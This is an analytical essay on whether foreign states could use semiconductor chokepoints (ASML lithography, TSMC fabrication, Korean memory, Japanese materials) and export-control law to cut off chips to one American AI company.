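# Could foreign states cut off one AI firm's chips? Sanctions and semiconductor chokepoints as coercion against a single company

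## The question, and the ideas needed to answer it

Advanced AI systems run on specialised chips, and no country makes them alone. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures them with machines from the Netherlands, memory mostly from South Korea, and materials and tools from Japan. Governments have already used this division of labour against China by forbidding their companies to sell it the best chips and chipmaking machines. A newer question is whether governments could use their control over the same inputs to restrain a single company.

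Suppose an American AI firm has become too strong for its own government to restrain. Officials rely on its systems, it wins in court and in Congress, and it continues work that other countries think is dangerous. Ministers in the Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea consider stopping its supply of chips. They have authority over companies that carry out stages of chip production which the firm does not own and could not quickly copy, but they have no authority over the firm's managers and cannot inspect its offices. Below, the AI firm is called the target firm, the United States its host state, and the four countries supplier states. A cut-off is a state's ban on supplying a named buyer with an input, directly or through others.

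Nothing like the opening case has happened, and the most telling recent event shows that a host state still commands its leading AI firms, at least those that choose to obey. On 12 June 2026 the US government sent the AI company Anthropic an export control directive that barred every foreign national, including the company's own foreign employees, from two of its models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter arrived at 5:21 in the afternoon, and complying meant switching both models off for all customers. Fortune (2026) reported that the company did so late the same day. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay from an AI research group, sketches one way such a case could arise. A company with a monopoly on the best AI lobbies hard, fights antitrust suits and tries to make the government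 over-reliant on its services. The essay describes the end result, one company outproducing the rest of the world, as plausible but unlikely, and as possible only if no government steps in.

### How a chip reaches an AI firm

Chipmakers use lithography machines to print circuit patterns on silicon with light. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines, with optics from the German firm Zeiss. Older chips need only deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, and the Japanese companies Canon and Nikon compete with ASML in selling DUV machines.

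ASML sells its machines to foundries, which make chips to other firms' designs. TSMC is the leading foundry. Separately, memory makers stack memory chips into high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. Advanced packaging then joins the processor and memory into one unit, and TSMC does most of this too. The chip designer, usually Nvidia, places the order and sells the finished product. The buyer is often a cloud company, which fills data centres with the chips and rents out their computing power. At the end of the chain, the AI developer rents from the cloud company or runs its own data centres.

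The AI firm is several sales away from the companies that matter most. ASML sells machines to TSMC, TSMC makes chips for Nvidia, Nvidia sells them to a cloud company, and the AI firm may not be named until the cloud company bills it. A Dutch minister who wants to stop that firm's chips has to restrict machines that also make chips for hundreds of other customers.

A chokepoint is a stage of a supply chain controlled by one or very few suppliers, with no quick substitute. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) notes that buyers have to look for substitutes at each stage, because a second chip designer helps little if both designers use the same foundry, packaging line or memory supplier. An AI firm that leaves Nvidia for a rival, or designs its own chip, may still have to wait for manufacturing capacity at TSMC.

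Money also cannot always get a buyer past a chokepoint. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, separates two ways in which a concentrated input can do harm. The first is through price, and the harm depends on the input's share of the product's cost. If an input makes up 1 per cent of a chip's cost, doubling its price raises that cost by only about 1 per cent. The second is through quantity, because if the input is unavailable, nobody can make the chip at any price. Akimitsu's example is gallium, a metal that China refines almost alone and that accounts for a negligible part of a chip's cost. Fabrication and memory account for more of the cost, so a price rise there would hurt more. A rich AI firm could probably pay it, but money would not help if every source refused to sell to it.

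### Controls on a country and controls on a firm

Most of the familiar chip controls apply to countries. The United States restricted chip exports to China in October 2022, and the Netherlands and Japan added their own controls in 2023. Clingendael's *How AI Chips Became a Tool of Global Power* (2025) describes these measures as meant to slow China's progress in AI by keeping ASML, Canon and Nikon from selling it their best machines. An exporter under such a rule has to ask where the goods are going. Enforcing this is not trivial, since goods pass through third countries, but customs officers and shipping papers exist to establish where goods are going.

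A control on a named firm requires the exporter to ask who the end user will be. This may be easy to answer for a finished product with one buyer. But a lithography machine will print chips for years, for anyone who books time on it, so the exporter can hardly know the end users on the day of sale. The United States has nonetheless used such controls against Chinese companies, above all the telecoms maker Huawei. In those cases a great power was acting against a rival's firm, whereas here smaller allies would be acting against a firm of the great power that protects them.

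Most proposals to use Europe's leverage have been aimed at a whole country or at AI development everywhere, rather than at a single firm. *The EU could hold AI capabilities development hostage if they wanted to*, a short online essay, argues that the EU could stop AI chip production worldwide by halting exports of EUV machines and Zeiss optics, though only slowly, because the machines already installed would keep running. The Dutch commentator Boekestijn (2026), in *Europa moet trachten wederkerigheid af te dwingen bij de VS*, wants the United States to lose access to ASML machines unless Europe gets the best American models. He concedes that Dutch export law provides no basis for commercial retaliation and that ASML itself depends on American technology, including a subsidiary in San Diego.

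### Weaponized interdependence

The theory behind proposals like these comes from the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019), who set out to explain how trade and communication networks that businesses built for efficiency became instruments of state power. They describe a network as a set of nodes (banks, exchanges, factories) joined by ties. They argue that globalisation tends to concentrate ties in a few hubs, rather than spreading them out and leaving everyone dependent on everyone else, as an older view held. Newcomers attach themselves to nodes that already have many ties, because those nodes are cheaper to use, have more information, and connect to more partners. Rivals then struggle to displace these hubs, because they must persuade many users to move at once.

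A state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it or shut others out. Farrell and Newman call the first the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could see every cell, and the second the chokepoint effect. They call the use of either "weaponized interdependence", and they say the state can shut out private actors as well as other states.

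Their theory requires a state to have both physical or legal jurisdiction over the hub and domestic laws and agencies that let it use the hub. Their cases show how much the second condition can matter. SWIFT, the messaging system through which the world's banks arrange payments, has its headquarters near Brussels. But Europe had nothing like the US Treasury's sanctions office, so the EU could control SWIFT only when its member states agreed unanimously on formal sanctions, and then under American prodding. The United States could read much of the internet traffic that crossed its territory, but it had no institutions for cutting another state off from the network. Similarly, Dutch ministers need a statute that lets them use a monopoly on Dutch soil.

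Farrell and Newman add that states that share the hubs may have to coordinate. This is clearly true for payments if banks could all reroute them through a second hub. Chip production differs somewhat, because every advanced chip must pass through the same series of stages. A ban at one stage is therefore enough in principle, as long as no supplier in another country offers the same input. The Netherlands meets that condition for EUV machines, but South Korea does not quite meet it for HBM, since the American company Micron also makes some.

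In 2019 Farrell and Newman thought that only the United States and a couple of others, chiefly the EU and increasingly China, stood to benefit from weaponized interdependence, though smaller players might cause disruption. They studied finance and the internet, and mentioned supply chains only in passing. In 2025 they wrote in *The Weaponized World Economy*, published in Foreign Affairs, that the United States must now defend itself in a world where "other powers can leverage chokepoints of their own."

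The theory needs some adjustment when the target is a company. A company has no border, so it can buy through a subsidiary, a cloud provider or a friendly reseller, and officials have to trace ownership and contracts instead of shipments. Sanctions can also bankrupt a company, whereas a country under sanctions grows poorer but continues to exist. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, recalls that American measures threatened to bankrupt the Russian aluminium producer Rusal and the Chinese telecoms firm ZTE, which Washington had neither expected nor intended. Finally, the company's host state has hubs of its own and may use them to retaliate against the supplier state. Even a government that cannot control the firm may well defend it, out of pride or because the economy depends on it. The United States, for example, could answer a Dutch ban by withholding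 the American parts that ASML needs.

### What a cut-off could be for

States might stop a firm's chips for three reasons, and a measure that serves one of them can fail at the others.

Foreign states may want the firm to change its conduct, for example by stopping a training run or admitting inspectors. Threatening the firm with harm, or inflicting some initially, to get such a change is coercion in the strict sense, as distinct from simply weakening the firm. In *A Framework for Geoeconomics*, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) model this kind of power. In their model, it comes from a state's ability to coordinate threats across separate economic relationships, so that a target that refuses a demand in one relationship is punished in several. A supplier state could therefore add other threats to the loss of chips, such as closing its own market to the firm's products.

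Suppose a firm would lose L if it were cut off and C if it did as the states ask. Let p be the firm's own estimate of the probability of a cut-off if it refuses, and q its estimate if it obeys. Its expected loss is then p × L if it refuses and C + q × L if it obeys, so it has reason to yield only if (p − q) × L is greater than C. A firm that expects a cut-off with 60 per cent probability if it refuses and 50 per cent if it obeys will count only a tenth of L as a reason to obey. Supplier states that want a concession must therefore convince the firm both that they would cut it off if it refused and that they would not if it obeyed.

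Drezner's summary of the research on sanctions finds that they tend to work when the demand is clear, other states cooperate, no outsider comes to the target's rescue, and sender and target do not expect further conflict with each other. Control of a hub makes cooperation less necessary and rescue harder. But Drezner concludes that such control makes attempts at coercion more likely while leaving the conditions for success much the same. American financial sanctions brought no concessions from Iran or Venezuela, though the threat of penalties did sway companies and governments in allied Europe. This contrast slightly favors coercion in a dispute among allies, but less so if the AI firm expects more demands to follow.

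The states may instead want to slow the firm's growth, whatever it decides to do. In that case they don't need to make a demand or promise to relent, and the firm's beliefs hardly matter. They need a ban that lasts for years and leaks little. The controls on China are of this type, and Clingendael calls their effect contested, citing claims that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC has produced advanced circuits without the best Western machines. This aim also undermines the previous one. A firm that suspects its rivals' governments want it smaller whatever it does will estimate that q is close to p, and will spend its money on finding other suppliers.

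Foreign states may instead want to push the host state to act. Targeting a single firm then matters much less, because a ban that hurt many American companies would give Washington more reason to listen, as Boekestijn's proposal assumes. The effect of the pressure depends on why the host state has not already acted. If it is unwilling because the firm is profitable or popular, outside pressure could be enough to change its decision or give politicians an excuse to act. If it is unable, as in the opening case, pressure on Washington can achieve little unless the cut-off weakens the firm enough that the government can enforce American law against it again.

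### Four tests

Whether a supplier state could use its position against one AI firm comes down to four questions:

- Can it lawfully name the firm? Its export law must allow a ban on one company in a friendly country, on grounds that would survive in court.
- Can it reach the firm alone? The ban must follow the input through foundry, designer and cloud company without stopping everyone else's chips.
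- Can it hurt the firm in time? The firm already owns or rents chips that will go on working, and the harm must arrive before the conduct that the states fear.
- Would anyone believe it? A credible threat is one that the target believes, because the sender would be better off carrying it out than backing down.

How much each of the four questions matters depends on the coalition's aim. A coalition that only wants to slow the firm needs reach and endurance, but it doesn't need the firm to believe its threat. One that wants Washington to act can use a blunter ban, though this does more harm to the coalition and its own companies. Changing the firm's conduct is the most demanding aim because it requires a yes to all four questions, and a weak answer to one weakens the rest. For example, a firm has little reason to believe the threat today if its lawyers think the ban is illegal or its engineers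 expect no harm from it for three years.

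## Which inputs an AI firm needs and which states can withhold them

Whether a state can withhold an input depends on who else could supply the buyer, and a small alternative supplier helps a single firm more than it helps a country. If TSMC stopped serving the whole United States, no other foundry could make up the volume. But if it cut off only one AI firm, a foundry a tenth of its size might be big enough to supply that firm, provided the foundry had spare capacity and the firm had time to redesign its chips.

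In late 2026, however, AI demand has filled most of the plants described below, so a firm that loses one supplier has to outbid customers already waiting for another. The shortage also means that a supplier loses less money by cutting a firm off, because it can sell the goods to the next buyer.

### The Netherlands: lithography machines

A lithography machine projects the pattern on a plate, called a mask, onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating. Engineers estimate the smallest feature it can print with a formula called the Rayleigh criterion:

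CD = k₁ × λ / NA

CD, the critical dimension, is the width of that feature. λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the optics gather, and k₁ covers whatever else engineers can improve in the process. The best DUV machines hold a film of water between lens and wafer, which is why the industry calls them immersion machines. They use light of 193 nanometres and have an NA of 1.35, so with k₁ at 0.3 they print features about 43 nanometres wide. ASML's standard EUV machine uses light of 13.5 nanometres with an NA of 0.33, which gives about 12 nanometres, and its newest model, with an NA of 0.55, gets down to about 7. (The "3-nanometre" in the name of a chip generation is a label and no longer measures any part of the chip.)

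EUV light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, is hard to make and steer. In *Challenges to Chokepoints*, Dylan describes how a laser strikes droplets of tin 50,000 times a second, hitting each one twice and heating it to about 220,000 degrees Celsius so that it emits the light. Air and glass both absorb EUV light, so it has to travel through a vacuum and bounce off mirrors with coatings only nanometres thick.

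An EUV machine costs between $150 million and $400 million, according to the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. In July 2026 ASML (2026) said it could make about 65 standard EUV machines that year. It planned to raise capacity by 30 per cent in 2027, to about 85 machines, and was looking into a similar increase for 2028. According to HardverFokusz.hu's *Rekordot döntött az ASML 2026 harmadik negyedévében* (2026), ASML sold 17 EUV machines in the third quarter and has practically filled its order book for 2027 and 2028. Euronews' *ASML posts record sales and warns it can’t keep up* (2026) reports that the company warned its planned supply will fall short of demand in both years.

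A handful of chipmakers buy ASML's machines. In its annual report for 2025, ASML attributes 23.9 per cent of its sales to its largest customer and 38 per cent to its two largest together. *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control* (Casteels, 2026) identifies the largest as TSMC. Customers in Taiwan and South Korea each accounted for about a quarter of sales and those in Europe for less than 1 per cent, so a Dutch ban would fall almost entirely on foreign factories.

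The nearest substitute for EUV is to expose the same layer several times with an immersion machine, a method called multi-patterning. The Chinese foundry SMIC sold 7-nanometre chips in 2022 without owning any EUV machines. The American Enterprise Institute estimates that Chinese plants use one and a half to two times as many machine-hours per wafer as TSMC does with EUV. According to the institute, SMIC's 5-nanometre process costs 40 to 50 per cent more than TSMC's and may yield as few as 20 usable chips in every hundred. A rich AI firm might accept those costs.

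But ASML also ships 90 per cent of the world's immersion machines, so the Dutch government has authority over most of the supply of the substitute. Nikon is the only other maker, and Canon competes in simpler DUV models. Chipmakers need DUV machines even for chips whose finest layers require EUV, because DUV prints most of the layers on those chips.

Germany also controls inputs to the same stage. Carl Zeiss SMT is the sole supplier of ASML's lenses and mirrors, and its output limits how many machines ASML can build. ASML writes that if Zeiss stopped delivering for good, ASML would "effectively cease to be able to conduct" its business. Trumpf, another German company, makes the lasers that strike the tin. The German government could therefore halt production of new EUV machines without Dutch help, though it would be acting one step further up the supply chain from the AI firm.

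### Taiwan: fabrication and packaging

A wafer goes through hundreds of steps in a foundry and can take up to six months to become finished chips. Workers and machines deposit a layer of material, coat it, expose it and etch it, then repeat this for the next layer. Small errors add up over so many steps. If each of 500 steps left 99.9 per cent of the chips intact, about 61 per cent would survive to the end. At 99.5 per cent per step, only about 8 per cent would. A competitor with the same machines as TSMC can still lack the experience that keeps errors down.

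TSMC took a record 72.5 per cent of the foundry market in the second quarter of 2026, according to data from the research firm TrendForce cited in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung came second with 5.9 per cent and SMIC third with 5.4 per cent, according to Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026). Those shares cover older chips as well as advanced ones. Clingendael put TSMC's share of the most advanced chips above 90 per cent in June 2025.

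TSMC makes the leading processors for Nvidia, AMD, Apple and the cloud companies that design their own AI chips. 蘇 (2026) reports in *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王* that AI processors kept TSMC's 5-, 4- and 3-nanometre lines full in the second quarter, and that its 2-nanometre line brought in revenue for the first time.

A target firm might reduce its dependence on Taiwan by changing foundries. Samsung and Intel both own EUV machines and offer leading processes to outside customers. Samsung's foundry took in $3.26 billion in the quarter, about a twelfth of TSMC's $40.2 billion. It could not take on all of TSMC's customers, but it could meet at least part of one customer's needs. In October 2026 HardverFokusz.hu reported that Anthropic was turning to Samsung for a 2-nanometre chip. A firm that moves to Samsung becomes less exposed to Taiwan but more exposed to South Korea, which already supplies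 most of its memory.

Packaging gives TSMC a second form of control over AI chips. An AI processor needs its memory within millimetres, because sending data over longer wires takes more time and power. TSMC's method, called CoWoS, mounts the processor and the memory stacks side by side on a thin slab of silicon containing thousands of fine connections. The slab then goes onto an ordinary base. For most of the AI boom, capacity for this step has been as scarce as fabrication capacity.

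There are better alternatives for packaging than for fabrication. Intel packages chips by a rival method, partly in New Mexico, and Samsung can do so in South Korea. Two specialist packaging companies, the American firm Amkor and the Taiwanese firm ASE, have taken on some of the work. A chip designer still has to adapt its product to the new method and test it. A buyer whose wafers come from TSMC also gains little from finding another packager if Taiwan has banned the export of wafers too.

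### South Korea: memory

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is made of ordinary memory chips that the manufacturer thins, stacks eight, twelve or sixteen high, and joins with vertical wires through the silicon. A chip at the bottom of the stack, called the base die, manages the traffic between the memory and the processor. The same processor does much less work with an older kind of HBM, or without any.

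Three companies make HBM for leading AI chips. Counterpoint Research, a market research firm, estimated that SK Hynix shipped 62 per cent of it in the second quarter of 2025, Micron 21 per cent and Samsung 17 per cent. SK Hynix and Samsung, both South Korean, together shipped nearly four-fifths. The split between them has probably shifted since then. 蘇 reports that new orders for HBM base dies helped to raise Samsung's foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, which suggests that its HBM business is growing.

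Nvidia is the largest buyer of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and it usually obtains the memory itself and sells it inside the finished product. A firm with its own chip design has to secure HBM separately or leave that to its design partner. This makes it a little easier for the South Korean government than for the Dutch government to identify the AI firm, because a memory maker often knows which processor its stacks will go into.

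Micron, the American alternative, might be large enough to supply one target firm, even if it could not supply the whole industry. But in 2025 it made its advanced memory mainly in Hiroshima, Japan, and Taichung, Taiwan, so two other supplier states had authority over the factories. Its first new plant in Idaho was not due to produce memory until 2027. A South Korean ban would therefore leave the target firm dependent on Japan and Taiwan allowing exports, at least for some time.

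Micron also has little spare output. ASML's annual report describes memory prices at the end of 2025 as higher than at any time in at least a decade, and 蘇 describes memory of every kind as still short in mid-2026. A firm that wanted more of Micron's output would have to take it from customers with contracts.

South Korea's production of this memory depends on foreign companies. SK Hynix arranged for TSMC to make the base dies for its current generation, HBM4, and both Korean companies use ASML's machines to print their finest memory layers.

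### Japan: materials and tools

Japanese companies supply many of the less visible materials a foundry consumes. The best known is photoresist, the light-sensitive liquid that coats the wafer before exposure. Light hardens or softens the resist it strikes, depending on the type. A developer then washes away the soft parts, and a gas or chemical etches the silicon below them while the remaining resist protects the rest. For EUV, the resist must respond to very little light and still leave clean edges a few nanometres wide.

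Japanese companies make roughly nine-tenths of the world's photoresist, by the usual estimates. ORF Middle East, a think tank in Dubai, names JSR, Shin-Etsu Chemical and Tokyo Ohka Kogyo as the dominant suppliers. The American company Qnity Electronics, which DuPont spun off in 2025, also makes resists, and South Korean companies have entered the business since Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals in 2019. *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) cites that episode as an example of leverage that led South Korea to learn to do without the supplier. But a foundry cannot simply switch to another resist, because it tunes its whole process to the one it uses. It has to test the new one layer by layer, and in the meantime it risks a lower yield.

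Two kinds of Japanese machine are harder to replace than the chemicals. The first spreads photoresist on wafers and develops it after exposure. Tokyo Electron sells about 90 per cent of these machines, and practically all of those that chipmakers connect to EUV machines. A lithography machine cannot run at a useful rate without one. The second inspects masks. A single flaw in a mask appears on every chip that a foundry prints with it, and some flaws show up only under EUV light. Only Lasertec, in Yokohama, sells machines that inspect patterned masks with EUV light. Foundries can also use electron beams or longer wavelengths, as the American company KLA's tools do, but these methods are slower or miss more flaws.

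Silicon wafers give Japan less leverage than the other inputs it could withhold. Two Japanese companies, Shin-Etsu and Sumco, sell about half of them, and companies in Taiwan, Germany and South Korea make most of the rest. GlobalWafers, the Taiwanese producer, opened a factory for full-size wafers in Texas in 2025.

Foundries and memory makers buy all of these goods in bulk for all their customers, so a drum of photoresist isn't tied to any particular AI firm. Japan is therefore no better placed than the Netherlands to target a single AI firm, and perhaps worse. However, a foundry uses up photoresist and must keep buying it, whereas a lithography machine keeps working for years after delivery.

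### What the suppliers need from the United States

Any supplier state considering a ban would have to weigh what its own companies buy from America. ASML is the most exposed because of how EUV was developed. In 1996 Congress cut the Energy Department's funding for EUV research, and Intel formed a consortium to continue it. ASML and Zeiss had begun a European effort, and the two efforts merged in 1999. Trade tensions with Japan kept Nikon and Canon out. ASML received a licence to manufacture EUV machines and two years later bought Silicon Valley Group, the leading American lithography company. By Dylan's account, that left ASML as the only lithography company with access to the American patents.

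American patents last twenty years from filing, so most of that early protection has presumably lapsed. ASML's American factories matter more now. In 2013 ASML bought Cymer, a San Diego maker of light sources, to speed up the development of EUV. Casteels writes that the light source in every EUV machine is developed and built there, and ASML's *San Diego at a glance* describes a research department and a factory on the same site. Cymer's work on lasers for DUV machines is also centred in San Diego. ASML's largest research base outside Europe is in Wilton, Connecticut, and its subsidiary HMI develops tools in San Jose that find defects with electron beams. Dylan writes that the chips inside all of these machines come from American designers using American design software.

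An American export ban on the light sources would stop ASML from finishing new EUV machines, and ASML could not soon build the sources elsewhere. The ban would also stop deliveries to Intel and to the plants that TSMC is building in Arizona. Cymer's San Diego factory, in turn, relies on laser modules from Germany. *Next year there'll be smartphones with EUV chips*, a TRUMPF interview from the early years of EUV production, includes Cymer's account of one arriving for testing in its laboratory. EUV production therefore depends on factories in the United States, Germany and the Netherlands, and losing any one of the three would halt it.

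Washington can also claim legal control over the finished machines, because its foreign direct product rule extends US export controls to goods made abroad with American technology, software or tools. Casteels expects that a strict version, covering anything with a single American component, would apply to nearly everything ASML builds.

TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix depend on etching, deposition and inspection machines from the American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, and those machines need American spare parts and engineers. The chipmakers' customers design chips almost entirely with software from Synopsys, Cadence and the American arm of Siemens. Tokyo Electron competes with the American toolmakers in several of these markets, but no supplier outside the United States covers all of them. Losing American support would affect a Taiwanese foundry's existing plants, whereas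 losing light sources would mainly affect the machines ASML had yet to finish.

Photoresist probably has the least American content of any input here. It is a mixture of chemicals that Japanese companies formulate largely at home, supported by long-established Japanese suppliers. However, JSR owns Inpria, an Oregon company that makes a newer, metal-based resist for EUV, and Tokyo Ohka Kogyo also has a factory in Oregon. For a coalition that wanted to start with the measure Washington could least easily obstruct at its source, withholding a Japanese chemical would be a better choice than withholding a Dutch machine. Withholding the chemical would also be a very blunt measure, for the reason already given.

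### How much production is moving to the United States

American governments have spent heavily since 2022 to bring chipmaking home, and companies have announced investments of hundreds of billions of dollars. How much this helps a target firm depends on how many advanced chips the plants this money funds can make, and when.

TSMC's first Arizona plant began volume production of 4-nanometre chips at the end of 2024. In 2022 TSMC planned for its first two plants there to process more than 600,000 wafers a year together, which is about 3.5 per cent of its total 2024 capacity of about 17 million. That percentage somewhat understates Arizona's importance, since most of the 17 million wafers were for older kinds of chip. At the start of 2026 TSMC expected its second plant, for 3-nanometre chips, to begin volume production in the second half of 2027. It has said that about 30 per cent of its capacity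 for 2-nanometre and later chips will be in Arizona once it has built all the plants it plans there.

Even the first plant could matter to a single AI firm, because 600,000 wafers a year, or half that, would make a great many AI processors. But in 2025 processors made in Arizona still had to go to Taiwan for packaging with HBM. Amkor began building a packaging plant in Arizona that autumn and aimed to start production in early 2028. Until enough packaging capacity opens in the United States, Taiwan can withhold chips that TSMC has already made in Arizona.

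Intel is further along in having both a leading process and packaging in the United States. Its 18A process, which it presents as a rival to TSMC's 2-nanometre generation, went into high-volume production in Arizona in late 2025, at first for Intel's own processors. Intel also bought the first of ASML's high-NA machines designed for mass production, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects USD71 billion in revenue by 2030*. Intel would be the obvious alternative for a target firm that had lost TSMC, but it has a short record of making large AI chips for outside customers, who cannot easily judge its yields before they commit.

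Samsung's plant in Taylor, Texas, was due to start making 2-nanometre chips in 2026, and Tesla signed a $16.5 billion contract in 2025 for chips from the plant. HardverFokusz.hu reported in October 2026 that the American foundry GlobalFoundries was returning to 7-nanometre chips, which it had abandoned in 2018, and building two new plants at Malta, New York. Seven nanometres is several generations behind, but Nvidia's main AI chip of 2020 used a process of that class, so a firm cut off from newer chips could still make some use of it.

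No one can build a leading chip plant without ASML's machines, so its deliveries are one way to check these plans. Tom's Hardware reports that the United States received only 12 per cent of the tools ASML sold in 2025, counted by units, compared with 25 per cent for South Korea and 22 per cent for Taiwan. The count mixes cheap machines with expensive ones, so it is a poor guide to EUV sales alone, but it suggests that Asia was still adding capacity faster than America.

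Memory production is moving to the United States more slowly. Micron's Idaho plant was due in 2027, and SK Hynix planned to start packaging HBM in Indiana in 2028, using memory chips from South Korea.

A foundry in Arizona or Texas still needs EUV machines from Veldhoven in the Netherlands, mirrors from Germany, and resist and coating tools from Japan. Moving fabrication to the United States therefore reduces Taiwan's leverage over American AI firms, but not that of the Netherlands or Japan.

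A few ventures are working on lithography itself. The American start-up xLight is developing a particle accelerator as a brighter source of EUV light, and the Commerce Department offered it up to $150 million in December 2025. xLight hopes to have a prototype by 2028. Its light would go into ASML's machines, so success would deepen American control over the light source, which already comes from San Diego, but leave the Dutch monopoly intact. Substrate, in San Francisco, wants to print chips with X-rays and without ASML. It raised $100 million in 2025 and aims to produce chips in 2028. No one has yet run such a process at commercial scale, and EUV took decades to reach that point.

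Canon already sells an alternative. Its nanoimprint machines press a patterned stamp into the resist and need neither EUV light nor Zeiss mirrors. Canon delivered one to a research consortium in Texas in 2024. Dylan explains that the stamps, which carry tiny features, wear down through repeated contact with wafers, and analysts do not expect the method to replace EUV for leading chips soon. If Canon solved this problem, the chokepoint would move from the Netherlands to Japan. An American firm would gain a second seller, but Japan might also be part of the coalition.

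ORF Middle East cites a December 2025 Reuters report that Chinese engineers had built a prototype EUV machine, which was not yet commercially viable. An American AI firm could benefit from the machine only if Beijing agreed to sell the chips made with it and Washington allowed the purchase.

The table lists the inputs in order from the machines to the finished chip. Shares are the latest available worldwide figures. The last column gives the American parts or know-how that the supplier could not quickly replace.

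| Input | State | Share | Nearest substitute | American content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | Netherlands | 100% (ASML) | Multi-patterning with immersion DUV, at higher cost and lower yield | High: light source from San Diego, research and parts from Wilton |
| EUV mirrors and lasers | Germany | Sole suppliers to ASML (Zeiss, Trumpf) | None | Low in the mirrors; the lasers work only with Cymer's source |
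| Immersion DUV machines | Netherlands | 90% (ASML) | Nikon, in Japan | High: many of the lasers come from San Diego |
| Photoresist | Japan | About 90% | Qnity Electronics; South Korean makers | Low |
| Coating and developing tools | Japan | About 90%, nearly all for EUV (Tokyo Electron) | None for EUV at scale | Some electronics and software |
| EUV mask inspection with EUV light | Japan | 100% (Lasertec) | Electron beams or longer wavelengths, including KLA's tools | Some electronics and software |
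| Silicon wafers | Japan | About half (Shin-Etsu, Sumco) | Makers in Taiwan, Germany and South Korea | Low |
| Leading-edge fabrication | Taiwan | Over 90% in 2025 (TSMC) | Samsung; Intel | High: process tools and design software |
| Advanced packaging | Taiwan | Most of the market (TSMC) | Intel, Amkor, ASE, Samsung | Moderate: process tools and design software |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea | 79% in mid-2025 (SK Hynix, Samsung) | Micron, with plants mainly in Japan and Taiwan | High: process tools and design software |

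## The legal power to cut off one named firm

American law has the most detailed rules on how a government can name one company and control anyone about to supply it with goods, so it is a useful standard for judging what the supplier states could do.

### How the United States lists a firm

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps the Entity List. When BIS first published the list in 1997, it covered organisations that might divert goods to weapons of mass destruction programmes. The grounds for listing are now much wider. Under BIS's *§ 744.11 License requirements that apply to entities*, officials may add a firm if "specific and articulable facts" give them reasonable cause to believe that it has acted against American national security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of doing so. The regulation gives examples, such as supporting terrorism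 and obstructing inspections, but does not limit officials to them. According to BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016), the firm's conduct need not involve American goods. Ministers in a supplier state with a law this broad could probably list an AI firm for a training run they considered dangerous.

An interagency committee decides whether to list each firm. Its members come from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, and sometimes the Treasury. BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744* sets out the procedure. Any member agency can propose a firm. Commerce, which chairs the committee, circulates the proposal, and the members vote within 30 days unless they all agree to postpone. A majority can add a firm, but removing one or easing its terms takes a unanimous vote. An agency that disagrees with the outcome can appeal to two higher committees and finally to the President.

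The firm has little say in its listing. BIS can publish the listing without prior notice or public comment, because Congress exempted export controls from the usual rules on making regulations. The firm can ask the committee to remove it, but it cannot appeal the decision within the department. Congress also barred the ordinary kind of lawsuit against a federal agency, so in court the firm can mainly bring constitutional claims or argue that officials exceeded their powers.

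The voting rules make a listing better suited to weakening a firm than to coercing it. One reluctant agency can hold up a removal, so officials cannot easily assure a firm that it will get its supplies back if it complies. The firm's estimate of q, the probability of a cut-off even if it obeys, therefore stays high. A supplier state that wanted concessions would do better to write the conditions for removal into the listing itself.

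Once BIS has listed a firm, suppliers need a licence to provide it with goods under American jurisdiction. BIS can require licences for all such goods or only some, and it sets a policy for judging applications, most commonly a presumption of denial. It could therefore let a firm have older chips but refuse it new ones. A listing does not automatically cover subsidiaries that are separate companies. In September 2025 BIS issued a rule that would extend listings to foreign companies at least half owned by listed firms. Skadden's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025), a law firm's note, describes how BIS suspended the rule that November under a trade deal with China. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends the suspension until 10 January 2027. Until then a subsidiary can keep buying if it does not act as a front for its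 parent.

A denial order is harsher than a listing. BIS can impose one as a penalty for breaking export law or as a protective measure. Under the standard terms in BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 764*, the firm may not buy, sell, finance or otherwise take part in any transaction involving American exports covered by the regulations. Nobody else may supply it with such items, finance its purchases, or install, maintain or repair the ones it already has. The ban on servicing would trouble an AI firm most, because it would deprive the firm of technicians for the data centres it has already filled, whereas a listing mainly affects future purchases.

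American officials cannot put an American company on the Entity List, because the statute covers only foreign persons. They must instead use other means, such as a denial order or the kind of directive that Anthropic received in June 2026. Supplier states such as the Netherlands and Taiwan would not have this problem, because an American AI firm is a foreign person to them. China has already used its own list this way. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports that Beijing put 16 American organisations on its export control list in April 2025 and banned sales to them of dual-use goods, meaning civilian goods with military uses. Beijing later suspended the ban, and in November 2026 it extended the suspension by two months, to end at about the same time as Washington's suspension of the subsidiaries rule.

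### How American law follows a chip made abroad

A listing would do little to stop a chip made in Taiwan if American law did not apply to the chip. Skadden's *Commerce Department’s New Export-Related Restrictions Inhibit Semiconductor Design* (2020) explains that the law applies only if an item comes from or is in the United States, contains more than a set share of controlled American content (25 per cent by value for China), or is the direct product of certain sensitive American technology. BIS put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, but many parts its suppliers made abroad met none of these conditions, so Huawei could still design a chip and have TSMC make it.

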